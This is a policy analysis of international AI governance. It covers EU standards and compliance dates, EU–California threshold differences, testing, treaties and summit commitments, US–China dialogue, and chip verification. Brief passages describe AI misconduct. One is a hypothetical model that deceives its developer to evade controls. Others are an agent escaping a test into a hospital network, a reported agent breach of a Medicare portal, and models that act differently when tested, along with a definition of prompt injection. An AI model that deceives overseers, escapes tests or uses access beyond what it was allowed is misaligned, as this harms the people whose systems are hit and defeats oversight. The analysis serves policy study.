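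A provider that follows EN 18286 is now presumed to meet the parts of Article 17 that the standard covers. A regulator who disagrees has to show where the provider falls short. A provider may ignore the standard, but must then demonstrate all of its compliance itself. If a member state or the European Parliament thinks a cited standard is inadequate, it can object, and the Commission may restrict or withdraw the citation.

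The presumption is narrow because EN 18286 covers only how a company organises its work. A company could follow the standard fully and still sell a system that makes many mistakes. Other subjects, such as risk management and cybersecurity, have separate standards, which were still in development in October 2026.

### The delay and the new dates

The Commission first wanted the whole set of standards by April 2025, and then by August 2025. The committees missed both deadlines, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing updated in October 2026. Companies then faced legal duties without the documents meant to explain how to meet them, and the EU postponed the duties.

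Parliament backed the change by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Simplification of the implementation of harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2026). The resulting law, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), blames the late standards and also the slow creation of national authorities. It sets these dates:

| High-risk systems | Original date | Current date |
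|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone uses in Annex III, such as hiring and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products under EU safety laws in Annex I, such as medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

The delay will have effects well after 2028, because systems already on the market when the rules start are exempt until their design changes significantly. Each extra month of delay therefore lets more systems qualify. Once a provider has lawfully sold one unit of a given type and model, it can keep selling others with the same design. Only systems intended for public authorities have a final deadline for compliance, 2 August 2030. Meanwhile, companies that follow EN 18286 are presumed to comply with a duty that does not yet apply.

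Standards for general-purpose models, such as the large language models behind chatbots, are further behind. The Commission had not requested any by October 2026. Developers of these models can sign a Code of Practice, which the Commission presents as a comparable tool, but the amended law confirms that codes of practice give no presumption of conformity. These are also the models that an international agreement on advanced AI would be most likely to cover. EUbusiness' *EU to strengthen standards development to improve EU competitiveness* (2026) reports October proposals by the Commission to speed up standard-setting in general and bring in more small companies.

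### Contracts, licences and trade rules

A standard can become compulsory in practice even if no law presumes that companies following it meet their legal obligations. A government could, for example, buy AI only from suppliers with an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. Texas's 2025 AI law instead creates an incentive by offering a legal defence to companies that substantially comply with NIST's framework for generative AI or a similar one. For many generative AI services in China, companies must pass a security assessment and register with the authorities before offering them to the public. TC260's text describes how to do the assessment.

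Trade law can lead countries to adopt standards they had little say in. The WTO's Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade tells members to base their technical regulations on relevant international standards, unless those would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate aim. A regulation that has a legitimate aim and follows an international standard is presumed not to create an unnecessary obstacle to trade. A government that writes its own rules may have to justify them, so small countries have a good reason to adopt ISO standards. The EU would presumably use the "inappropriate" exception if another WTO member challenged its choice of EN 18286 over ISO/IEC 42001.

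The agreement fits AI imperfectly. It covers goods, while customers mostly reach large AI models through online services. It also does not list the bodies whose standards count as international, so it is open to dispute whether IEEE standards, for example, qualify.

### Different definitions

Governments are closest to agreement on the most general terms. *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026), a Brookings Institution account of a meeting of officials and experts, reports that participants saw the OECD's definition of AI as one of the closest things to a universal reference point. Governments differ on the narrower terms that determine who has which obligations.

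The EU and California, for example, define an AI "incident" differently. Under the EU's AI Act, a serious incident can be a death, serious harm to property or the environment, or a breach of laws that protect fundamental rights. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, as enacted in September 2025, uses the term "critical safety incident" for a short list of events connected mainly with death, injury or catastrophic risk. If an AI hiring tool rejected applicants because of their ethnicity, that could be a serious incident in the EU but would not be a critical safety incident in California. If a model deceived its own developer to get around the developer's controls, outside any test, and so made a catastrophe materially more likely, California's law would require a report even if nobody had been hurt. The EU definition requires some actual harm or breach. An international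 database that combined the two sets of reports would therefore be counting different kinds of events.

Definitions also change within one jurisdiction. The 2026 amendments to the AI Act narrowed the definition of "safety component", which helps determine whether AI in a product is high-risk. Whether a component has a safety function now depends on its provider's intended purpose, and features that only assist users or improve efficiency do not count. Some systems may therefore have left the high-risk category even though neither the systems nor the requirements changed.

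### Different thresholds

Suppose a company trains a general-purpose model with 3 × 10^25 FLOP and offers it to customers in both Europe and California. Training would take about four weeks on the 25,000 chips in the earlier example. The training compute is three times the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP but only 30% of California's threshold of 10^26.

The AI Act presumes that a model above 10^25 has "high-impact capabilities" and classifies it as a model with systemic risk. California's law applies to "frontier models", and this is not one. The consequences are very different:

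| Duty for the 3 × 10^25 model | EU AI Act | California's frontier AI law |
|---|---|---|
| Notify the regulator | Within two weeks of meeting the threshold, or of knowing that it will | None |
| Test the model | Evaluations, including adversarial testing | None |
| Manage risks | Assess and mitigate systemic risks | None |
| Report incidents | Serious incidents, without undue delay | None |
| Protect the model | Adequate cybersecurity | None |
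| Maximum fine | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |

The company must also prepare the documents the EU requires from every provider of a general-purpose model, including a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. California separately requires a summary of training data for generative AI, regardless of how much compute is used.

If the company used more than 10^26 FLOP to train the model, it would also become a frontier developer under California law. It would have to publish a transparency report before releasing the model and report critical safety incidents within 15 days, or 24 hours if they posed an imminent risk of death or serious injury. If its annual revenue exceeded $500 million, it would also have to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and could face penalties of up to $1 million per violation. For a company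 with revenue of $10 billion, the EU's maximum fine would be $300 million.

The EU and California compute thresholds have different legal effects. The EU presumes that a model above its threshold poses systemic risk, but the provider can argue that the model exceptionally does not, and the Commission can designate a less compute-intensive model that it considers just as capable. The Commission can also change the threshold without a new law, a power that the 2026 amendments kept. California's threshold is part of the definition in the statute, so a model either exceeds it or does not. A presumption seems the better design because improved algorithms keep reducing the compute needed for a given ability, but it gives regulators more to argue about.

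The laws also count compute differently, so two governments could both set a threshold of 10^26 operations and still have different thresholds in practice. The AI Act counts floating-point operations, and its preamble includes compute used to produce synthetic training data. California's law also counts integer operations. It includes compute from the original training run, fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material modifications, but does not mention synthetic data.

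### Different tests

TC260's 2024 requirements set unusually exact pass marks. A provider needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. When people check a sample of 1,000, at least 90% of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a set of questions it should refuse, and no more than 5% of a set it should answer. Some of the unacceptable content is political, such as incitement to subvert state power. The AI Act requires evaluations of systemic-risk models under "standardised protocols" but does not name any. A European regulator would learn rather little from a pass in China and has no European pass mark to compare it with.

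The main attempt to bring testing methods together began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, now called the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The UK AI Security Institute's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* says the network has refocused on the science behind evaluations. Britain coordinates the network, according to Digital Watch's *Global network strengthens AI measurement and evaluation*. It develops methods and shares them among government testing bodies, and its members have run three joint exercises.

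The first joint test was a pilot on Llama 3.1 405B, a Meta model with publicly available weights. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, members documented and compared their methods and discussed how the differences affected results. They also ran the model on two evaluation platforms, Moonshot and Inspect, to help make such tools work together. The published lessons cover how to run a joint test rather than how well the model performed.

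The second exercise, in February 2025, tested whether models follow safety rules equally well in different languages. Singapore, Japan and Britain led it, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025). Testers gave two open-weight models more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili. The prompts covered five areas, among them privacy, violent crime and attempts to bypass safeguards. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025) also compared AI graders with human ones. Safeguards varied by language and type of harm, and the AI graders sometimes disagreed with the human ones. A test in English with an automatic grader could therefore produce different results from a test of the same model in Telugu with human graders.

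In July 2025 the network published a third exercise, on AI agents, which plan actions and use tools to carry them out. *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources, 2025) lists fraud, cybersecurity and leaks of sensitive information among the subjects. Agents are harder to test consistently than chatbots because a result can depend on which tools the agent has and how long it is allowed to keep trying.

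These exercises are good evidence that method matters, but a poor guide to how far two institutes would disagree in a real dispute, because the participants were cooperating and mainly wanted to improve their techniques. The UK AI Security Institute names nine participants in the third exercise: Singapore, Japan, Australia, Canada, the European Commission, France, Kenya, South Korea and Britain. The same nine took part in the second. Neither list includes the United States or China, whose companies build most of the leading models.

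The network has since started to write down its methods. After a meeting in Seoul, described in the UK AI Security Institute's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*, it released guidance that members can share. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026) covers terminology and how to run an evaluation, track the results and find errors in the test itself. *Establishing the shared foundations for collective AI security*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site, calls for shared benchmarks and testing environments as the next step. One of its priorities is prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in a document or web page for an AI system to follow.

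### Regulatory arbitrage or normal variety

Regulatory arbitrage means moving an activity to wherever the rules are lightest. In the United Nations University's *The AI Governance Arbitrage*, the university's rector, Tshilidzi Marwala, warns that if one country demands strict tests of advanced models and another does not, developers may move to the second, and avoiding safety rules becomes a competitive advantage. Marwala adds that large companies can pay for lawyers who understand dozens of regimes, while start-ups often cannot.

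The company with the 3 × 10^25 model has a reason to prefer California's rules, but it cannot avoid the EU's by training the model elsewhere. The consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever they are based. To avoid the EU's rules, the company would have to give up its European customers, which is expensive. Meta nevertheless withheld a version of its Llama models from Europe in 2024 and blamed unpredictable regulation.

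Marwala does not give an example of a developer that moved its training to avoid safety rules. The risk seems greater for small countries, whose markets a company can do without. It is also greater for models that a company trains abroad and uses only inside its own offices there, because a law enforced through market access is hard to apply to them.

Others consider divergent standards normal. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Fragmentation in AI Governance Is the New Normal. Time to Embrace It* argues that the rules that matter will increasingly develop in the organisations that use AI, such as banks, hospitals and city governments. Participants in the meeting that Tanner and colleagues describe broadly agreed that having many instruments is not a problem in itself. One participant distinguished real divergence from apparent divergence, where governments are moving in the same direction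 at different speeds. There was also a worry that harmonisation would drift towards the weakest rules everyone could accept.

This camp favours the crosswalk, a document that matches the requirements of one framework to those of another. Participants suggested mapping national frameworks to NIST's framework, the Group of Seven's code of conduct and ISO/IEC 42001, so that a company could see where complying with one largely satisfies the others and avoid a lot of duplicated paperwork. But the remaining differences can be important. A company could use a crosswalk between ISO/IEC 42001 and Article 17 to see how much of its existing work it could reuse, but it would still need to close the gaps that led the EU to commission a new standard. A crosswalk also cannot do much about differing thresholds, so a model that California exempts may still be covered in the EU.

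Mutual recognition goes further, and usually means that each government accepts test results and certificates from approved bodies in the other's territory. A 1998 agreement between the EU and the United States did this for products such as telecoms equipment. The two sides kept their own rules, so an American laboratory still had to test products bound for Europe against European requirements. Tanner and colleagues say such an arrangement for AI would need common terms, benchmarks and assessment procedures, which are mostly missing. Marwala also wants mutual recognition of core safety standards, so the disagreement is more about how much harm fragmentation does than about what to do next.

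The relaxed view of divergent standards is probably right for most commercial uses of AI. A bank that has to meet slightly different rules in Singapore and France will face some extra costs, and each country will mostly bear the effects of its own rules. The relaxed view is less convincing for the most powerful models, because a lax rule in one country could endanger people in all the others.

### Measuring compliance with a treaty

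A treaty would turn these differences into disputes between governments. Imagine one that bans the release of any model able to complete more than half of an agreed list of hacking tasks. A model has a 10% chance of success each time it tries any task on the list, and each try is independent. The developer's own government allows one try per task and reports a score of about 10%. A foreign institute allows ten tries and counts a task as completed if any of them succeeds. Its expected score is

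1 − 0.9^10 ≈ 0.65,

or 65%, well over the limit. Both governments have tested the right model on the right tasks and reported the results honestly. Unless the treaty specifies the number of tries, neither can prove the other wrong. It would also need to specify the tools the model may use, and whether the tester may give it extra training first.

Standards also differ on which computation counts toward a limit. For example, a treaty might set a limit of 10^26 FLOP without specifying which operations count. If a developer uses 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP for training and another 0.2 × 10^26 to produce synthetic data for it, the total under the AI Act's method is 1.1 × 10^26, which puts the state in breach. If only the operations mentioned in California's law count, the total is 0.9 × 10^26 and the state has complied. Inspectors with perfect records from every chip could confirm both totals but still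 couldn't determine whether the state had broken the treaty.

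## What governments have agreed and how much of it binds

No international agreement yet contains a limit on AI training as exact as that 10^26. What exists is a treaty on AI and human rights, a series of summit declarations, some promises that companies made at governments' request, and a new channel between the United States and China for reporting incidents. The main commitments rate as follows on obligation, precision and delegation, and on whether anyone checks that the parties keep them:

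| Commitment | Obligation | Precision | Delegation | Verification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Council of Europe AI convention (2024) | High for states that ratify | Low | Low | Low |
| Summit declarations, Bletchley to New Delhi (2023–2026) | Low | Low | None | None |
| AI companies' Seoul commitments (2024) | Low | Moderate | None | Low |
| G7 Hiroshima reporting framework (2025) | Low | Moderate | Low | Low |
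| US–China dialogue and incident channel (September 2026) | Low | Low | None | None |
| US–China understanding on military AI (November 2026) | Low | Low | None | None |
| UN mandate on autonomous weapons (November 2026) | Undecided | No text yet | Undecided | Undecided |

None of these commitments is both binding and precise. The human rights treaty binds the states that ratify it, but its terms are vague. The companies' fairly specific promises are voluntary.

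### The Council of Europe convention

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. In September 2024 it opened for signature a Framework Convention on AI, human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Ten parties signed on the first day, including the United States, Britain, Israel and the EU, and Canada and Japan followed in February 2025. The convention binds a state only once that state has ratified it and it has entered into force. Entry into force requires five ratifications, including at least three from Council of Europe members, followed by a wait of three to four months. No signatory ratified it in the first year. China, by comparison, approved the agreement founding the World AI Cooperation Organization in under four months.

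Article 3 requires each party to apply the convention to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf, such as a contractor that screens benefit claims for a ministry. A state must also "address" the risks from other companies, but it can choose how. It declares either that it will apply the convention's obligations to them or that it will take "other appropriate measures", and it may change its declaration at any time. Suppose two banks in different countries use the same system to refuse loans. One government has applied the convention's obligations to companies, so it must make sure rejected customers can complain effectively. The other has chosen different measures and issued some guidance to banks, and it can also plausibly say that it complies.

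The convention also excludes most of what worries people about advanced AI. A party need not apply it to activities that protect its national security interests, although those activities must still respect international law and democratic institutions. The convention does not cover national defence at all, and it covers research on systems not yet available for use only if testing could interfere with people's rights. A government that trained a very large model for its intelligence services could therefore keep the whole project outside the convention, and no international body can review its claim that national security was at stake.

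The duties that remain are loosely worded. Parties must, for example, have "adequate transparency and oversight requirements" suited to the context. They must also assess whether some uses of AI need a moratorium or ban, but a state that considers a ban and decides against it has still complied.

Each party to the AI convention must report on its implementation within two years of joining and periodically after that. The reports go to a conference of all the parties, which can discuss them and make recommendations but cannot carry out inspections or impose penalties. Parties that disagree about what the text means must settle the dispute through negotiation or other peaceful means. Each state must also set up independent oversight at home, which may matter more. People in Council of Europe countries, unlike those in Canada or Japan, can also take a government to the European Court of Human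 Rights, but only under the much older European Convention on Human Rights, because the AI convention gives the court no role.

### Summit declarations

Britain hosted the first AI safety summit at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The EU and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". They agreed to study the risks, cooperate on policy and meet again.

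The next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, came closest to a verifiable commitment. Ministers from 27 countries and the EU said that by the following summit, in Paris, they would develop proposals on thresholds for severe risk, the points at which a model would be too dangerous without further safeguards. China did not sign. The Paris statement of February 2025, which had around sixty signatories, contained no thresholds and dealt mostly with inclusive and sustainable AI. The United States and Britain refused to sign it, and Britain complained that it was unclear about global governance and weak on national security. The governments that had promised thresholds faced no consequences for missing their deadline.

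More than 80 countries, including the United States and China, endorsed a declaration in New Delhi in February 2026. It put more emphasis on access to AI and its economic benefits, and its initiatives were voluntary. In a little over two years, the number of signatories had roughly tripled and the summits had moved away from the catastrophic risks that prompted the first one. The broader text probably explains much of the growth.

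The summits led to the network of government testing institutes and to a regular scientific report on AI safety chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. Both needed staff and money from a few willing governments, but no state had to limit what it does.

### The companies' Seoul commitments

Sixteen companies made separate promises in Seoul, among them OpenAI, Google, Meta and China's Zhipu AI, and a few more signed later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit. In it, the company had to explain how it would assess severe risks, at what thresholds it would consider them intolerable, and what it would do as a model approached those thresholds. If safeguards could not keep the risks below the thresholds, the company promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all".

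This is more precise than anything the governments signed, because it has a deadline, a required document and a condition for stopping. But each company sets its own thresholds, so a company can avoid ever having to stop by setting them high or describing them vaguely.

*Evaluating AI Companies' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored the twelve frameworks that companies had published against 65 criteria based on risk management in safety-critical industries. The scores ranged from 8% to 35%. A company that adopted all the best practices found among the twelve would have scored only 52%. Almost none of the companies had quantified the risk they would tolerate or specified the capabilities at which they would pause development.

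The criteria demand more than the Seoul text does, so the low scores don't mean that companies broke two-thirds of their promises. The missing pause thresholds are harder to excuse, because a promise to pause means little if nobody knows when it applies. The study also assessed only what companies wrote, not what they did.

Checking conduct from outside is difficult. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used public evidence to score sixteen companies on an earlier set of voluntary promises. The average score was 53% overall but only 17% for protecting model weights, where eleven companies scored zero. Some of those companies may well have had good security that they preferred not to describe. An outsider cannot tell that apart from having no security, which is a recurring problem for verification.

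Nobody has the authority to decide whether a company has broken the Seoul commitments. In August 2025, sixty British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking them because it had released its Gemini 2.5 Pro model in March and published the details of its safety tests only weeks later. Google replied that it was keeping its commitments. The commitments call for transparency but set no deadline for publishing test details after a release, and the complaint lapsed.

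### The Hiroshima reporting framework

The Group of Seven's Hiroshima process produced a code of conduct for AI developers in October 2023. The code recommends eleven actions, such as testing models before release and investing in security. In February 2025 the OECD launched a reporting framework in which companies fill in a questionnaire about how they follow the code, and the OECD publishes their answers. About twenty organisations took part in the first round.

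Companies are easier to compare when they answer a common set of questions than when they publish a dozen frameworks with different headings. But the questions mostly cover what a company does, without setting a standard it has to meet. A company that honestly described a very weak testing programme would fully meet the framework's requirements. The OECD does not audit the answers, and companies can choose not to take part. A company that publishes false answers does run some risk, because a national regulator or court could act against it under domestic law on deceptive business practices, but only where that law covers the statement.

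### The US–China dialogue and incident channel

The United States and China held official talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024 and then none for more than two years (Xiao 2026, *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*). The American delegates were technical experts, while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials, according to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*. Presidents Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed in Beijing in May 2026 to resume the talks.

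The new dialogue began as part of trade talks. China's commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026), said the first session took place during September's economic consultations. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent and Chinese Vice-Premier He Lifeng met in New York that month. Trump and Xi endorsed the dialogue in Washington a few days later, and each government published its own account of the result.

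Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese account, which records agreement on a "China-U.S. AI Dialogue" to discuss risks and benefits, with the next exchange "in November 2026", and on a bilateral communication channel for AI incidents. The White House fact sheet, quoted in Yonhap's *Trump, Xi agree to establish AI communication channel* (2026), calls the forum the "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue", puts the next exchange "by November 2026" and describes a channel for "SI incidents". Trump prefers "super intelligence" because he thinks "artificial" makes the technology sound fake, so the two governments probably mean the same thing. However, they have not agreed on a name for the technology or a definition of an incident.

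Neither text specifies who will staff the channel, how serious an incident must be to require an alert, or what the other side should do after receiving one. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) cites Christopher LaRoche, who warns in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that without shared criteria one side could mistake a technical failure for an attack. If an AI agent escaped from a test at an American company and got into a Chinese hospital's network, a quick call might stop Beijing from treating it as a government operation, but only if Washington knew about the escape. An OpenAI agent breached an Australian Medicare data portal in June 2026, and nobody told the Australian government until September, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Manoj Harjani, a researcher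 in Singapore quoted in Lim and Kok's *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* (2026), thinks the channel is an achievable way to build confidence but doubts how well the two sides will use it. Lim and Kok also note that the plan has no role for private companies.

Older hotlines between the United States and China have a poor record. Lim and Kok recall that American officials could not reach their Chinese counterparts in 1999, after American planes bombed China's embassy in Belgrade by mistake. Sun Chenghao of Tsinghua University is more hopeful, arguing that a channel of this kind requires the two sides only to recognize shared vulnerabilities, not to have strategic trust. That is a fair argument for creating the channel, but it would help only if officials answered when the other side called.

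It is unclear whether the November round took place. On 10 November Bessent said that the leaders' meeting in Shenzhen the following week would advance the dialogue, according to ChinaTechNews.com's *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. A week later the governments had not announced a date for a separate session. Trump and Xi did discuss AI in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Yonhap had earlier interpreted the September wording as referring to that meeting. But neither Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) nor Bessent's public account afterwards mentions a working session of officials. The agreement's text does not specify whether the leaders' conversation could count as the exchange or whether experts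 had to meet. Both governments kept their word if the conversation counted, but if experts had to meet, those accounts give no sign that they did.

### Human control of military AI

The most striking announcement from Shenzhen came from the American side, when Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). Later in the interview he said, more narrowly, that "no major military operation" should start without a human being involved. That wording might not cover an air-defence system that shoots down a single missile, which his first version would.

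China's official report of the meeting does not mention military AI. According to Xinhua, Xi said the two countries should work together to guard against safety risks and make sure AI always stays under human control. That is compatible with what Bessent described but much more general. Trump told NBC that the leaders favoured "minimum guardrails" and had not discussed a definition, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026). On the same day, he said he would not allow strong regulation of AI.

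Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Keeping humans "involved" could mean that an officer approves every strike, or that an officer starts an operation in which software picks hundreds of targets. Nobody has said what makes an operation "major" or whether cyberattacks count. Compliance would also be very hard to verify, because a drone looks the same from outside whether or not a person approves its targets.

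Xi had already agreed with Trump's predecessor, Joe Biden, in 2024 that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons, according to The Standard's *China US should work together to promote AI development governance Beijing*. A nuclear launch is a single identifiable decision, so both sides at least know what that promise covers. The Shenzhen understanding is vaguer because it covers far more. It may also change very little, since a 2012 Pentagon directive already required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and it is hard to imagine either military wanting software to start a major operation without orders.

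A related commitment may be more useful. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that the two countries agreed in September to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their militaries. The memorandum could cover an accident with an autonomous weapon, although neither side has said it will.

### The mandate on autonomous weapons

On 21 November, two days after the Shenzhen meeting, governments at a UN arms conference in Geneva agreed to start developing international rules for autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without further human action. The Science Diplomat's *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty* (2026) reports that experts have two years to draw up a text and that governments have not decided whether it will be legally binding. The United States had proposed a five-year path to a non-binding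 agreement, and Russia has also resisted binding rules.

This is progress after 13 years of discussion, since diplomats now have a deadline for a text. An earlier round produced eleven guiding principles in 2019, including one that says humans remain responsible for decisions to use these weapons. But the talks have worked by consensus, so any large military power can block a text or withhold its agreement until the text is weakened.

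Supporters of a binding treaty on autonomous weapons may eventually face the same choice that supporters of a landmine ban did, between a weak text that includes the main military powers and a strong one that leaves them out. Consensus talks on landmines produced only modest restrictions, so Canada and other governments negotiated a full ban elsewhere and opened it for signature in 1997. More than 160 states joined, but the United States, Russia and China did not. States also banned blinding laser weapons, in 1995, but they did so before any army had come to depend on them. Autonomous weapons look more like landmines, because armies already use weapons with considerable autonomy and expect to rely on them more.

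### Britain's proposed Manchester Compact

Britain wants to use its 2027 G20 presidency to pursue a "Manchester Compact" on AI. Prime Minister Andy Burnham announced the plan on 30 November 2026 in *We need to draw a line in the sand*, a statement from his office. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use.

The G20 compact is only a proposal, so there is no commitment to rate yet. Its independent checks are the interesting part because hardly any existing commitments include them. They may also be the first part members drop, since the G20 works by consensus and includes the United States, China, Russia and India. It does not normally adopt treaties, and Trump had ruled out strong regulation less than two weeks earlier. To get every member's agreement, the compact might keep the words "independent checks" but let each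 government decide who is independent and what they may check.

### Why governments prefer soft commitments

The best reason for governments to avoid binding rules is uncertainty. They don't yet know which capabilities will prove dangerous or how to measure them reliably, so a binding rule could commit them to the wrong limit. James Andrew Lewis, who has negotiated with China for the United States, said at an October event described in China Daily's *Experts chart practical ways for AI dialogue* (2026) that arms control is not a suitable framework for AI at this stage. He argued that the two countries see the risks differently and lack the data that such negotiations need. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment suggested technical exchanges instead, such as on how to test a model that behaves differently when it detects that it is being tested.

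Governments can also agree on soft commitments much faster than on treaties. Britain announced the Bletchley summit in June 2023 and had its declaration five months later. The Council of Europe began negotiating its convention in 2022, opened it for signature two years later and then waited for ratifications, long enough for AI companies to release several generations of models.

Ratification is especially hard in the United States, where a treaty needs the support of two-thirds of the Senate. In 1999 the Senate rejected the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty by 51 votes to 48, although an American president had been the first leader to sign it. A president can agree to something like the Shenzhen understanding without asking the Senate, but the next president can drop it the same way, so other governments have less reason to rely on it.

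A government can also abandon a summit declaration by ignoring it, whereas leaving the Council of Europe convention requires formal notice and a wait of at least three months. The landmine treaty is harder to leave. When Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave it in 2025 because of the threat from Russia, each had to explain its reasons to the other parties and wait six months. The procedure did not stop them, but it gave their neighbours and rivals time to prepare, and six months' warning could be very valuable in the case of a secret AI project.

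Some of these reasons are more defensible than others. Avoiding a premature limit can make a later agreement better, but a state that mainly wants an easy exit is asking others to trust a promise it may not intend to keep. Outsiders find it hard to tell which of these motives a state has.

### Does soft law become hard law?

Optimists see the present commitments as a first stage. Their best historical example may be nuclear accidents. In 1985 the International Atomic Energy Agency issued voluntary guidelines on which accidents states should report to their neighbours and what information they should share. The Soviet Union was slow to tell anyone about the Chernobyl disaster in April 1986. Five months later, governments adopted a binding convention on early notification, which entered into force the following month. They moved this quickly partly because the guidelines already contained much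 of the content, but reporting accidents involving nuclear weapons remained voluntary.

Some soft commitments on AI have already hardened into law. The companies that signed in Seoul promised to publish safety frameworks, and within about eighteen months California had made this a legal duty for the largest frontier developers. The EU and the Council of Europe also both drew on the OECD's non-binding definition of AI in their own legal texts. But this hardening has come mostly through legislators in individual jurisdictions, which limits who can be held to it. A California court can enforce the state's law against a company, but it cannot enforce anything against China.

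The opposing view is that a non-binding agreement can take the place of a binding one. At the 1992 Earth Summit, governments failed to agree on a forest convention and instead adopted a statement of principles with "non-legally binding" in its title. They adopted another non-binding instrument in 2007, and there is still no global forest treaty. Governments under pressure to act could point to the principles, so they had less need to make concessions for a treaty.

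Shaffer and Pollack argue that soft and hard law tend to reinforce each other when states broadly want the same outcome and disagree mainly about the details. When powerful states disagree about who should benefit and who should bear the burden, they use soft law to weaken or block hard rules they dislike. Overlapping institutions make that easier. Governments share an interest in avoiding an accidental war or an AI system that nobody controls, but the United States and China also each want to lead in the technology. Their theory therefore implies better prospects for reporting incidents than for limiting training.

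Britain may soon show whether a voluntary international agreement can lead to binding law. A parliamentary committee called for a dedicated AI bill in September 2026, but Burnham has indicated that international principles should come first, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). The Manchester Compact, which is voluntary and not yet agreed, could lead to a bill with similar terms. But if the negotiations drag on and the bill waits for them, the compact will have delayed binding legislation.

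The record suggests that soft law becomes binding when its text is specific enough to enforce and something makes further delay unacceptable. Chernobyl created that pressure in 1986, and governments based the binding text on the guidelines. A serious AI incident could create similar pressure, but Washington and Beijing have not published anything comparable to the guidelines. Kyle Chan of Brookings suggests, in China Daily's report, that they start by sharing limited information about incidents of concern, including cases already public, and build from there. Discussing a few past incidents and deciding which should have led to a call would give them a first draft.

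## Counting chips and finding data centres

Unlike any commitment governments have made so far, the hypothetical rule on training runs above 10^26 FLOP would require someone to look for secret runs. Most proposals for finding such runs start with the chips.

### Why verification starts with hardware

Unlike algorithms and model weights, chips are physical objects that need a building, electricity and cooling, and the largest models need many of them. *Securing the AGI Laurel*, an analysis by the think tank CSIS, reports that training GPT-4 took about 25,000 chips and cites estimates that a leading model could take up to millions by 2030.

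Few companies can make these chips. The Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC produced over 90% of the world's advanced semiconductors as of 2023, according to CSIS's *The Architecture of AI Leadership*. Scher and Thiergart count fewer than 20 factories for cutting-edge AI chips. Design is also concentrated. Epoch AI expects that in 2026 Huawei, China's biggest AI chip developer, will produce less than 4% as much computing capacity as Nvidia, the American market leader.

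*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) describes ten ways to detect a forbidden training run or data centre, grouped by whose cooperation each one needs. National technical means, such as satellite imaging, need no permission from the suspected state. Inspections need that state to let inspectors in, and methods built into the hardware need chipmakers to cooperate.

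Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for data centres. Few of the world's tens of thousands of data centres contain AI chips, and a developer can spread one training run over several sites. They think searching might be enough if only sites with more than 50,000 chips mattered, but they consider it less reliable than tracking chips.

### The comparison with nuclear material

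The International Atomic Energy Agency already runs an accounting system for uranium and plutonium. The operator of each facility records what arrives and leaves, and periodically measures what is there. Inspectors check the records and calculate how much material is missing:

missing = opening stock + receipts − shipments and known losses − closing stock

They also measure samples and put numbered seals on containers to show whether anyone has opened them. Satellite images help them check what states declare and decide where to go.

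The same calculation works for chips. Suppose a company declares 100,000 in January, buys 20,000 during the year and scraps 5,000. Inspectors should find 115,000 in December, and if they find 113,500, the company has to explain the missing 1,500. Chips are in one respect easier to account for than plutonium, because they come in whole units that can carry serial numbers. A plant that processes plutonium as powder or liquid cannot measure it exactly, so small discrepancies are normal.

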